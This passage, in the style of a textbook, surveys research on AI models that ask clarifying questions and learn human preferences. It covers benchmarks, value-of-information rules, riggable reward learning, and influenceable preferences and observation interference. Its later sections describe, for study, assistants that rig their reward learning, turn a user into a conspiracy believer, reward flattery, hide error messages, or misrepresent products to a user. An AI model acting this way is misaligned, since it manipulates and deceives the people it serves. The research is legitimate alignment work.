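Someone who asks an assistant to find a present for their nephew has left out most of what they want. The assistant can guess or ask, which is the same choice as in the parcel problem. Here the hidden θ is what the user wants, and the assistant asks a question instead of requesting a demonstration and commits to a task instead of delivering the parcel.

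The parcel learner had two possible destinations and one useful request. An assistant that works in ordinary language starts with no list of intents or questions, so the language model has to generate both and estimate the probability of each answer, and it can get any of these wrong.

### A user who is still working out what they want

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, turned three existing benchmarks into problems of this kind: shopping on Amazon, professional office work, and coding tasks on a command line. Their POMDP has these parts:

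- The state consists of the full task description $x^*$, the user's current intent $i_t$ and the conversation so far. The description plays the role of θ and never changes. The intent is the part of it that the user has in mind at turn $t$. The assistant sees only the conversation.
- The assistant's action is a message, which either continues the conversation or commits to a task and ends it.
- For the transitions, one language model plays the user and replies from $i_t$ alone. Another, which knows $x^*$, then rewrites $i_t$, moving it as far towards $x^*$ as the conversation justifies.
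- The reward depends on how well the assistant has identified $x^*$, minus a charge for each turn.

This model differs from the earlier ones because the user's intent can change. A simulated user who wants a toy excavator may start with "I need something to keep him busy". A question about construction vehicles might get only "not sure", but it raises the subject, so the user may have a view a turn later. A greedy rule does not include this later benefit in the question's value.

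To measure progress, Dai and colleagues stop after every turn and have the assistant rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation. One is $x^*$. For shopping, the other 14 are the top results of an Amazon search for the same kind of product. For the other two benchmarks, a language model made them by altering details of $x^*$, such as prices or file names. If $x^*$ is in place $k$ when the assistant commits at turn $T$, the reward is

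$$1.5\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{14}\right) - 0.02\,T$$

Moving $x^*$ up by one place raises the score by 0.107, as much as five extra turns lower it, so each question has only a small penalty. The models were not given this formula. They were told to ask one short question per turn until they were confident.

### How often models find the right task

In July 2026, Dai and colleagues reported results for 14 models: three sizes of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, five sizes of Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1. All ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Newer models have come out since. The table gives the average percentage of conversations in which the model ranked the right task first when it committed. Random guessing would score 6.7 percent.

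| User's first request | Shopping | Office work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 22.0 | 27.6 | 32.2 |
| In between | 24.3 | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| Specific | 27.9 | 88.0 | 78.1 |

Shopping stays hard even with specific requests, probably because 15 products from one search are so alike. On vague requests, a mid-sized Qwen3.5 had the best result in shopping (54 percent), and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best results in office work (40 percent) and coding (61 percent).

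Some models hardly asked anything. When requests were vague, GPT-5.4 committed after 1.2 to 2.4 turns on average, depending on the benchmark. The Claude and Gemini models took about four to six turns, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model took six to eight. Dai and colleagues also estimated the entropy of five models' beliefs from the probabilities they gave to the 15 candidates. In shopping, GPT-5.4's entropy was no lower when it committed than at the start of the conversation.

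Asking more questions was not enough to find the right product reliably. The smallest Qwen3.5 reduced its entropy in shopping by 29 percent of the maximum, more than any other model measured, but it found the right product only 16 percent of the time. Lower entropy makes a learner more accurate on average if its model of the user is accurate, but Qwen3.5 often became more certain of the wrong product.

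### People as assistants

Dai and colleagues also had 50 people take the assistant's place in shopping, and these people found the right product 48 percent of the time. This figure can't be compared with the 22 percent in the table, because the simulated users in this test began with specific requests and there were only five products. On the same products, the models' median was about 26 percent, and the best model, GLM-5.1, reached 37 percent. The gap between GLM-5.1 and the people is 11 points, with a standard error of about nine points, so it could be due to chance.

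People also had a lower average reward than every model, 0.64 compared with 0.70 for the worst model. The reward depends on the whole ranking, and when people missed the right product, they put it around eleventh place or worse. They may have ordered only the top of the list carefully.

When the models read the people's conversations and made their own guesses, their median accuracy rose to 49.5 percent, and eight of the 14 models beat the people's guesses. The models could therefore interpret good answers but had not asked the questions that would produce them, which helps to explain the people's success.

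The smallest Qwen3.5's accuracy on vague shopping requests rose from 15.2 percent to 19.6 percent after it learned to imitate 500 successful conversations, and to 23.6 percent after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of conversations in which the model was confident but wrong from 53 to 19 percent, mostly because it was more often uncertain when wrong. On the five products from the human study, however, the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 27.5 percent, barely above the untrained model's 26.6 percent.

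### Putting a price on the next question

A designer can have a language model calculate whether a question is worth asking instead of training it to ask. Dong and colleagues, whose greedy rule appeared with the parcel problem, published such a method in January 2026 and tested it on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The language model estimates the probability of each intent, proposes a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers, and predicts how a user with each intent would reply. The greedy rule then uses these estimates to decide whether to ask.

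In the main test, the assistant plays 20 Questions. Naming the right animal out of 100 is worth 1 point, and naming the right disease out of 15 is worth 10 points. The scores below are GPT-4.1's totals over ten animal games and one diagnosis.

| Rule for asking | Score if a question costs 0.01 | Score if a question costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask when the model thinks it necessary | 10.26 | 2.89 |
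| Ask until confidence passes the best threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Ask the best fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 |
| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 |

The value-of-information rule needed no tuning, while finding the best confidence threshold and the best fixed number of questions meant trying several values of each. The rule also adapts to the stakes. In one animal game, the model using it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca at 55 percent confidence. When the model had to reach 90 percent confidence before stopping, it needed 17 questions to get the same answer. In one diagnosis, the model using the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with 90 percent confidence in the wrong disease. With the value-of-information rule, it asked four more questions and identified the right one.

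The same diagnosis shows that a rule that looks only one question ahead can stop too early. The model estimated the value of another question at 0.34 after the second answer and 2.15 after the third. With a penalty of 0.5 per question, the rule would have stopped after the second answer and missed the more valuable fourth question.

Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it won by as much as 1.36 when the penalty per question was 0.05. But it lost by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. Greedy selection alone cannot explain the negative score, because a greedy learner with accurate beliefs asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the penalty, so on average it does at least as well as a learner that never asks.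 Unless the result was bad luck, Gemini must have overestimated what the answers would be worth.

### Corrections and hedged answers

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose assistant weighs a question against an attempt that the user can correct, published their tests in September 2026. For each decision about an ambiguous question, the assistant goes through these steps:

1. It writes five interpretations of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as its belief.
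2. It writes five possible questions and predicts the reply to each one under every interpretation.
3. For each predicted reply, it updates the belief, drafts an answer and rates how well the draft would serve the user.

The assistant asks the best question if the average rating, minus a penalty for long messages, is higher than the value of answering now. It looks ahead only to the user's reply and a single correction, so it still chooses questions greedily, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call the estimate myopic.

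The first test used factual questions with several possible meanings, and an automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.619 when it was given the reference answer to rephrase. The table gives each method's best result between these two scores.

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, if users can correct | Score |
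|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |

The scores differed only slightly, but the number of interruptions changed more. When users could correct a wrong answer, the value-of-information assistant asked fewer questions and relied partly on those corrections, while the information-gain assistant kept asking. A majority vote among 20 sampled decisions scored 0.564 when the first answer was final, but it took more than three times as much computation.

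Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could respond to an ambiguous question by covering several meanings in one answer. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. With some reasoning allowed, its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, because the judge did not penalise length. An answer that covers several meanings scores fairly well whichever one the user intended, so asking a question adds little. The parcel learner cannot hedge in this way because it cannot deliver to both places.

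The second test took place in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant prepared a meal for someone with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. All the assistants in the table used Llama 3.1 70B and served users they had not interacted with before.

| Assistant | Questions | Preferences satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 9.5 | 42.9 |
| Always asks | 22.4 | 50.8 |
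| Value of information, belief over whole sets of preferences | 2.0 | 33.0 |
| Value of information, separate belief for each preference | 2.2 | 49.5 |
| The same, with examples of other users | 2.0 | 56.0 |
| Knows the preferences | 0 | 65.5 |

Asking two questions chosen by value worked about as well as asking 22 routinely. The rule for choosing questions accounts for only part of this success, because the same rule did little better than never asking when the assistant held a belief over whole sets of preferences. A handful of complete sets can easily miss the right one, whereas separate beliefs about each preference let the assistant get some preferences right even when it gets others wrong, as in the Minecraft assistant's cell-by-cell predictions.

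*MIGU* (2026) applies an even simpler greedy rule to a robot that is unsure what an instruction refers to. The robot keeps the smallest set of interpretations whose probabilities add up to at least 90 percent. It then compares acting on the most likely one with asking a single yes-or-no question about a property such as colour or position. The method leaves out longer dialogues so that the robot can respond quickly.

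### Rewarding the whole conversation

Searching every possible sequence of questions is impractical in ordinary language, so *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an assistant, the small model Qwen3-8B, to help people describe an image they want. Each training example starts from a detailed description of a photograph. The researchers hide between one and 15 details and turn the rest into a request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own description. Its reward is the share of hidden details that this description contains.

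The reward comes only at the end, so no question needs to be useful by itself. Let $V(h_t)$ be the expected reward from writing the description after $t$ answers. The gains from $n$ questions add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1})\big] = V(h_n) - V(h_0)$$

because all the values in between cancel. Asking whether anyone is in the picture may add little to the description, but it makes it possible to ask what the person is wearing. Training rewards the pair of questions for what they achieve together. In each round, the assistant holds 32 conversations about the same request, and its habits shift towards those that recovered more than the average. It does not search ahead when it talks to a user, but the habits it has learned take later questions into account. The reinforcement learning by Dai and colleagues also rewards only the end of the conversation.

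Training raised the share of hidden details recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent when there were as many questions as hidden details and the user answered them all. Without questions, the trained model recovered about 14 percent and the untrained model about 15 percent, so the improvement came from the conversation and not from better guesses. Some of the improvement came from asking for more at once, since the trained model's questions were at least 20 words longer on average and the answers were longer too. When the models could choose how many questions to ask, the trained versions recovered 45 to 58 percentage points more than the untrained one. Adjusting for the number and length of the messages reduced this advantage to between 6 and 17 points.

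The assistant learned what to ask much better than when to stop. During training, it always asked one question per hidden detail unless the user stopped first, so it never practiced deciding when to stop. When M R and colleagues let it decide, it usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Dai and colleagues' model did have to learn when to commit, because it lost 0.5 if it reached 15 turns without committing.

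The benefits carried over to people, though on a smaller scale. In a study published in October 2026, 76 participants each described six photographs, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, and could stop answering at any time. With the trained assistant they answered 2.8 questions per photograph instead of 4.9 and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9, although they read and wrote more words. The final images were also closer to the photographs. The conversation improved the image's score on a standard similarity measure by 0.016 with the trained assistant and by 0.0085 with the untrained one.

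### When the user is another language model

Apart from that study and a few smaller checks, all these assistants talked to simulated users. Dai and colleagues compared their simulated users with 75 people who each chose a product they had bought on Amazon. Three models found the right product 41 percent of the time with the real people and 42 percent with simulated versions of them. But these people knew exactly what they wanted, so the comparison does not cover vague requests, where the models did worst. The scores also depend on how slowly the simulated user's intent develops. When the researchers gave the user a fixed, specific intent from the start, GPT-5.4's average reward rose from about 1.0 to 1.2.

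Simulated users can also be too strict. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases, but accepted ten of the 18 answers it had rejected. An assistant that practises with such a user will expect more corrections than real people would make. In a separate test, the researchers had the simulated user evade a fifth of the questions with replies like "I don't remember exactly". The value-of-information assistant still did well, although its model of the user did not include such replies.

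Users' patience is harder to simulate. M R and colleagues trained one version of their assistant with simulated users who stopped answering at a random point. It did no better with impatient simulated users than the version trained with patient ones. The stopping point did not depend on what the assistant had asked, whereas participants in their study stopped sooner with the assistant that asked better questions, perhaps because they felt they had told it enough. The researchers suggest making a simulated user's patience depend on how much important information it has yet to convey.

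## When the learner can bias what it learns

A learner that influences its evidence might steer that evidence towards a reward that is easy to satisfy. Suppose the parcel learner would earn 10 for a correct delivery to A but only 1 for a correct delivery to B. It would be better off if the demonstrator wanted A, so it might look for requests that lead it to conclude that the demonstrator does.

If θ never changes and the learner updates its belief by Bayes' theorem, no request can favour A on average. From a belief of 0.5, a fork demonstration moves the belief in A to 0.8 half the time and to 0.2 the other half, and the average of the two is 0.5. The same is true of any request $x$ and any belief:

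$$\sum_{a_H} \Pr(a_H \mid x, b)\, b_{x,a_H}(\theta) = \sum_{a_H} \pi(a_H \mid x, \theta)\, b(\theta) = b(\theta)$$

The first step is Bayes' theorem. The second holds because the probabilities of everything the demonstrator might do add up to 1.

Asking until the desired answer comes up doesn't help either. Suppose the learner requests forks until the A-branch leads by two, which gives a belief of 16/17 in A. This eventually happens if the demonstrator wants A, but has only a 1/16 probability of happening if the demonstrator wants B. Overall, the learner succeeds 17 times in 32. In the other 15 cases it keeps asking forever, while its belief in A falls towards zero. The average belief is 17/32 × 16/17, which is still 0.5.

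A false belief would not pay anyway, because the reward for the delivery depends on the true θ.

### Rigging and influence

Both protections assume that the right reward is a fact about the world before the learner acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies learners for which this may not be true. The designers of these learners write a rule for which reward to adopt after each complete history of actions and observations. Stuart_Armstrong (2017) had pointed out in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* that this description covers question-and-answer sessions, cooperative learning and passive observation, since each ends with probabilities for the candidate rewards.

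In the main example, a child can become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to value and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier, so a child who adopts the banker reward earns 10 and one who adopts the doctor reward earns 1.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the learner only discovers something that the world had already settled. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ of each reward $R$ in each possible world $\mu$, such that after any history $h$

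$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

A process is unriggable if the reward function that the learner expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is riggable. Which properties the child's process has depends on what the parents would say:

| The parents' answers | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
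|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree, either answer equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | No |
| Independent, either answer equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't raise the chance of hearing "banker". But if the parents disagree, the child's reward depends on which one the child asks, so no fact about the world determined it beforehand.

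Being unriggable is the same as having the averaging property, and a second example shows that this is not enough. A coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and the program normally earns 1 point if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it may choose to earn the point if the other colour wins instead. With or without this swap, each colour's victory is the goal half the time, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the swap, because it can then earn the point by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

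Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, that makes the same predictions and gives the same expected reward function after every history, so the best behaviour is the same under both. But the constructed rewards can be strange. For the child with independent parents, the reward is $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$ if both would say banker, where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker and doctor rewards. It is $1.5R_D - 0.5R_B$ if both would say doctor, and an equal mixture if they disagree. No designer would choose these rewards, so the theorem does not show that an unriggable process is a good one.

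Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour. Suppose the mother would say banker, the father would say doctor, and asking the mother costs 1 point whichever reward is right:

| The child asks | Score under the banker reward | Score under the doctor reward | Reward the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
| The father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

Asking the father is better under both rewards. The child still asks the mother, because it then scores 9 by the reward it adopts afterwards, compared with 1 if it asks the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learner with an unriggable process never makes such a dominated choice if it plans optimally. Conversely, the rewards of every riggable process can be relabelled, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the optimal learner does make one.

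A riggable learner may also avoid learning. In a gridworld version, money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south, and each step reduces the return by 0.1. The agent can predict that both parents would say doctor, but its learning rule gives each of the two rewards a probability of one half until it asks. It takes the money without asking and expects a return of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor reward, it has earned −0.1 and could have earned 0.9 by going to the stethoscope.

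The proposed remedy defines the right reward as the one the learner would have adopted under a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother. The learner's actual behavior then cannot change which reward is right. In the gridworld with independent parents, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer. By the mother's standard it earns 2.45 on average, while the agent with the remedy walks further and earns 5.0. However, the designers must choose the default and define terms like "asking" and "parent" in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so this protection makes it harder to correct the designers' mistakes.

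### When the demonstrator model is wrong

In the POMDP for active IRL, θ is part of the world, so learning it is uninfluenceable. But the averaging property holds under the learner's own predictions of what the demonstrator will do. If those predictions are wrong, the belief can drift in one direction even though the learner never tries to move it.

Suppose the parcel learner can choose among five forks. At four of them, the demonstrator takes the better branch 80 percent of the time, as the learner assumes. At the fifth, the learner assumes 90 percent, but the person always takes the A-branch out of habit. The learner expects 0.53 bits of information from a demonstration at the fifth fork and 0.28 from one at any other, so it always asks for demonstrations at the fifth. After two, it assigns A a probability of 0.99, whatever the person wants. A learner that picked forks at random would usually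 recover. If the person wants B, one demonstration at the fifth fork multiplies the odds on A by 9, but four demonstrations, one at each of the other forks, together typically divide those odds by about 28.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) emphasises that an active learner relies on its model both to choose data and to interpret them. In one of the paper's tests, the learner fits a straight line to the curve $y = 1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$. Suppose $x$ runs from 0 to 4. Information gain favours the two ends, where measurements determine a line's slope most precisely. The curve has a height of 1 at both ends, so the learner fits a flat line at 1, with a mean squared error of 2.13. The best possible line is also flat, but its height is 2.33 and its error is only 0.36. Measurements at the ends also don't show that the relationship is curved.

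*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) finds that active questions about preferences lose their advantage over random ones as the person's values move further from the assumed model, and in some cases do worse. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), random questions needed 958 answers to predict preferences with 10 percent error, and the best active rule needed 413. But with a linear reward model, even that rule never got down to 10 percent error. A more flexible model kept improving, though flexible models generally need more data to rule out alternatives.

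Some mistakes about the demonstrator matter much more than others. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in β, but that wide classes of models are not robust to even small errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. The result about β applies to inferring a reward from the person's whole policy. With only a few demonstrations, a learner that overestimates β will still become too confident and stop asking too soon. Assuming a perfect demonstrator is worse, since *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this model is not robust to any misspecification.

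These are worst-case results. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that a tiny error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but it gives conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In its experiments, more accurate models of the person consistently led to more accurate inferred rewards.

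The guarantee in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still holds if the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal, but the mistake, like a wrong β, adds a loss that more data cannot remove. The guarantee also requires that a single reward, close to the true one, explain the expert's behaviour in every environment, so it does not cover an expert who has a habit at one fork and acts normally at the others.

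Researchers have proposed several ways to make active selection more robust, and each has a price:

- Tang and colleagues multiply information gain by two factors. One favours questions that resemble the situations the learner will face later, and the other favours questions whose answers should offset the model's errors. This gave the lowest error in all three of their tests, but the designer has to know what the later situations will be, train an extra model and tune settings that affect one another.
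- Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood in Bayes' theorem with $\exp(-\omega \ell_\theta)$, where $\ell_\theta$ is a loss that can give less weight to surprising data. When some measurements were corrupt, their method located two hidden signal sources that ordinary information gain missed. The designer must choose the loss and the learning rate $\omega$, and few methods exist for choosing $\omega$ before any data arrive.
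- *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice of experiment as a max–min problem, which protects against bad cases. Caution of this kind generally means giving up some information when the model is right.
- *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) first works out which features of the reward the person's teaching left unclear, then asks the person to compare trajectories that differ in those features. The person has to answer extra questions, and the learner has to recognise the gap.

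Discounting the data would not correct the parcel learner's error. With the ordinary likelihood and $\omega = 0.5$, each demonstration at the fifth fork multiplies the odds on A by 3 instead of 9, so the belief still moves in the wrong direction, but more slowly. The learner also would not treat the person's habit as an outlier, because by then it predicts the A-branch.

### When the person's preferences change

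A model of the person can be right at first and become wrong later, as *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) shows for an assistant whose user learns during the interaction. A designer can allow for this by treating θ as a hidden state that can change over time, like any other in a POMDP. The learner's actions can then affect θ, and the expected belief after an action no longer has to equal the belief before it. The learner can make a convenient θ more likely by changing the person, and its belief will still be correct.

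Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem with a model in which θ may change and the assistant knows how. In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob values the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer who values each further one at 100. The assistant is right about what Bob wants at every moment. If it adds up his ratings as he gives them, three steps yield −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and converting him maximizes the total for any horizon longer than two steps.

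The designer therefore has to decide whose judgement counts, and Carroll and colleagues find a weakness in each of eight answers:

| Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at that step | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person has at the start | Later changes of mind count for nothing |
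| Those the person would have without the assistant | The assistant can't help people improve on them, and may still influence people badly |
| Those at that step, with the natural course of preferences left unchanged | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Those at that step, with no thought for later steps | Quick forms of influence still pay |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
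| All of them, with no set worse off than if the assistant did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

An assistant that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also end up influencing that person. Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial wish encourages him to write, then keeps him writing even though each step has a reward of −10 under his new preferences. If Bob is already a believer when the assistant learns his preferences, the assistant will keep him a believer and convert him again if he ever changes his mind.

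Carroll and colleagues compare judging by the final preferences to training language models on people's ratings of finished answers, which could reward flattery.

Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, when preferences can change from one set to another but not back, influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if it raises the long-run average rating. But a very short horizon favours clickbait, which an assistant that plans further ahead would avoid because it pleases users now and makes them distrust the recommendations later.

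The last rule in the table is their own proposal. An assistant that follows it may influence people, but only in ways that are at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences. A tutor or a therapy chatbot might pass this test. Bob's assistant has to do nothing, because Bob originally wanted no conspiracy theories. The designer also has to define "doing nothing", which is hard for a recommender system that must show something.

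### When the assistant controls what the person sees

An assistant can also affect what a person does by changing what the person knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) extends assistance games to players who may each see only part of the world. An action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have the same effects and the same immediate reward but give the person more information.

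An assistant that shares the person's reward often has reason to keep the person informed. Suppose it installs a program with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if the program works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the average reward from running the experiment is −0.5, so the person does nothing and the reward is 0. If the assistant switches logging on, the person runs the experiment only when the program works, and the average reward is 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant sees nothing that the person doesn't, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere with what the person observes. They contrast this with training on human ratings, which can reward a system for hiding error messages.

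An assistant with private knowledge may have a benign reason to interfere. For example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software toolkit for graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software but cannot tell the person directly, so it hides the incompatible ones, and the person can safely pick any version on the list. Each deletion on its own removes information, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible. When Emmons and colleagues define interference by the effect of the whole policy rather than of single actions, they find that some optimal pair of policies for the assistant and the person always avoids it.

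An assistant can also interfere with what a person sees in order to learn their preferences, which is a form of active IRL. For example, a person has to choose between two computers, both with ordinary processors. The assistant will later choose a computer for them, so it has to learn whether they prefer machines with graphics processors. It makes one of the two look like it has a graphics processor and observes which one the person picks. The person is acting on a false description and may end up with the computer they like less. A learner that rearranges a simulated building also sets up an informative choice, but it shows the person their real options.

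Neither kind of interference is needed if the assistant and the person can send each other unlimited messages. An optimal pair of policies then exists in which the assistant hides nothing and the person takes what they see at face value. Sharing all private information also makes planning easier, because the game becomes a POMDP. However, the proof doesn't account for the time messages take or the chance that people misunderstand them, and an assistant with many decisions to make can't ask about each one.

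The third motive for interference is that people make mistakes. Someone has to choose between two settings for a command, one of which is worth nothing and the other either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows the exact values. A summary shows only which setting is better, so the person values it at the average, 4. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the expected rewards are:

| β | Summary | Full manual |
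|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |

At $\beta = 1$, the manual hurts because the person often chooses wrongly when they know that little is at stake. At $\beta = 0.1$, it helps because knowing that the better setting is worth 7 prevents serious mistakes. An assistant with the wrong estimate of $\beta$ might therefore hide the manual from someone who needs it.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, where the person sees one attribute of each and the assistant sees the other attribute of some. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, in effect choosing for the person. When the person chose more carefully, hiding too many products destroyed information that only the person had. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the reward.

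Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they hide something and let users reverse that choice. For the CUDA list, the assistant would need to add little more than a line saying it has left out incompatible versions. For the two computers, disclosure would turn the trick into an ordinary question about which kind of machine the person prefers.
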